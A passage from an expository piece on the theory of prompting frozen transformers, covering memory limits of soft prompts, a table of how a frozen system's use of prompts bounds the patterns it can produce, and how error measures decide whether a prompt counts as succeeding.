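Counting is harder for soft prompts, because a vector of real numbers could in principle hold unlimited information. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the amount a transformer can memorise from a prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length, and that a transformer's memory is limited however long its context becomes. The approximation theorem of Hu and colleagues does not conflict with this, because they choose the transformer to suit the required accuracy and let the prompt grow as long as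 necessary.

The seven strings show how different assumptions about a frozen system lead to different limits on prompting:

| How the frozen system uses prompts | Prompts allowed for each task | Patterns it can produce, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the prompt | Any | 1 |
| It checks whether the prompt is a prefix of the query | One of the seven strings | 7 |
| It makes the same check for several prompts and accepts any "yes" | Up to four of the seven strings | 26 |
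| It reads the prompt as a list of answers | One string of seven letters | 128 |

Yuan's theorem describes the second row. Positive results such as that of Qiu and colleagues resemble the last row, because the theorist can design the system that reads the prompt. A user of an existing language model can't design it, and any row of the table could apply, depending on what the model learned in training.

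Whether a prompt succeeds also depends on how error is measured. For D, the prompt aa is wrong only at bb. Yuan counts this as failure, but in a theorem about average error, the error would be one in seven, or much less if the query bb is rare. A theorem that bounds the error at every input can agree with Yuan's standard. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, any output less than one half away from the right value rounds to that value.
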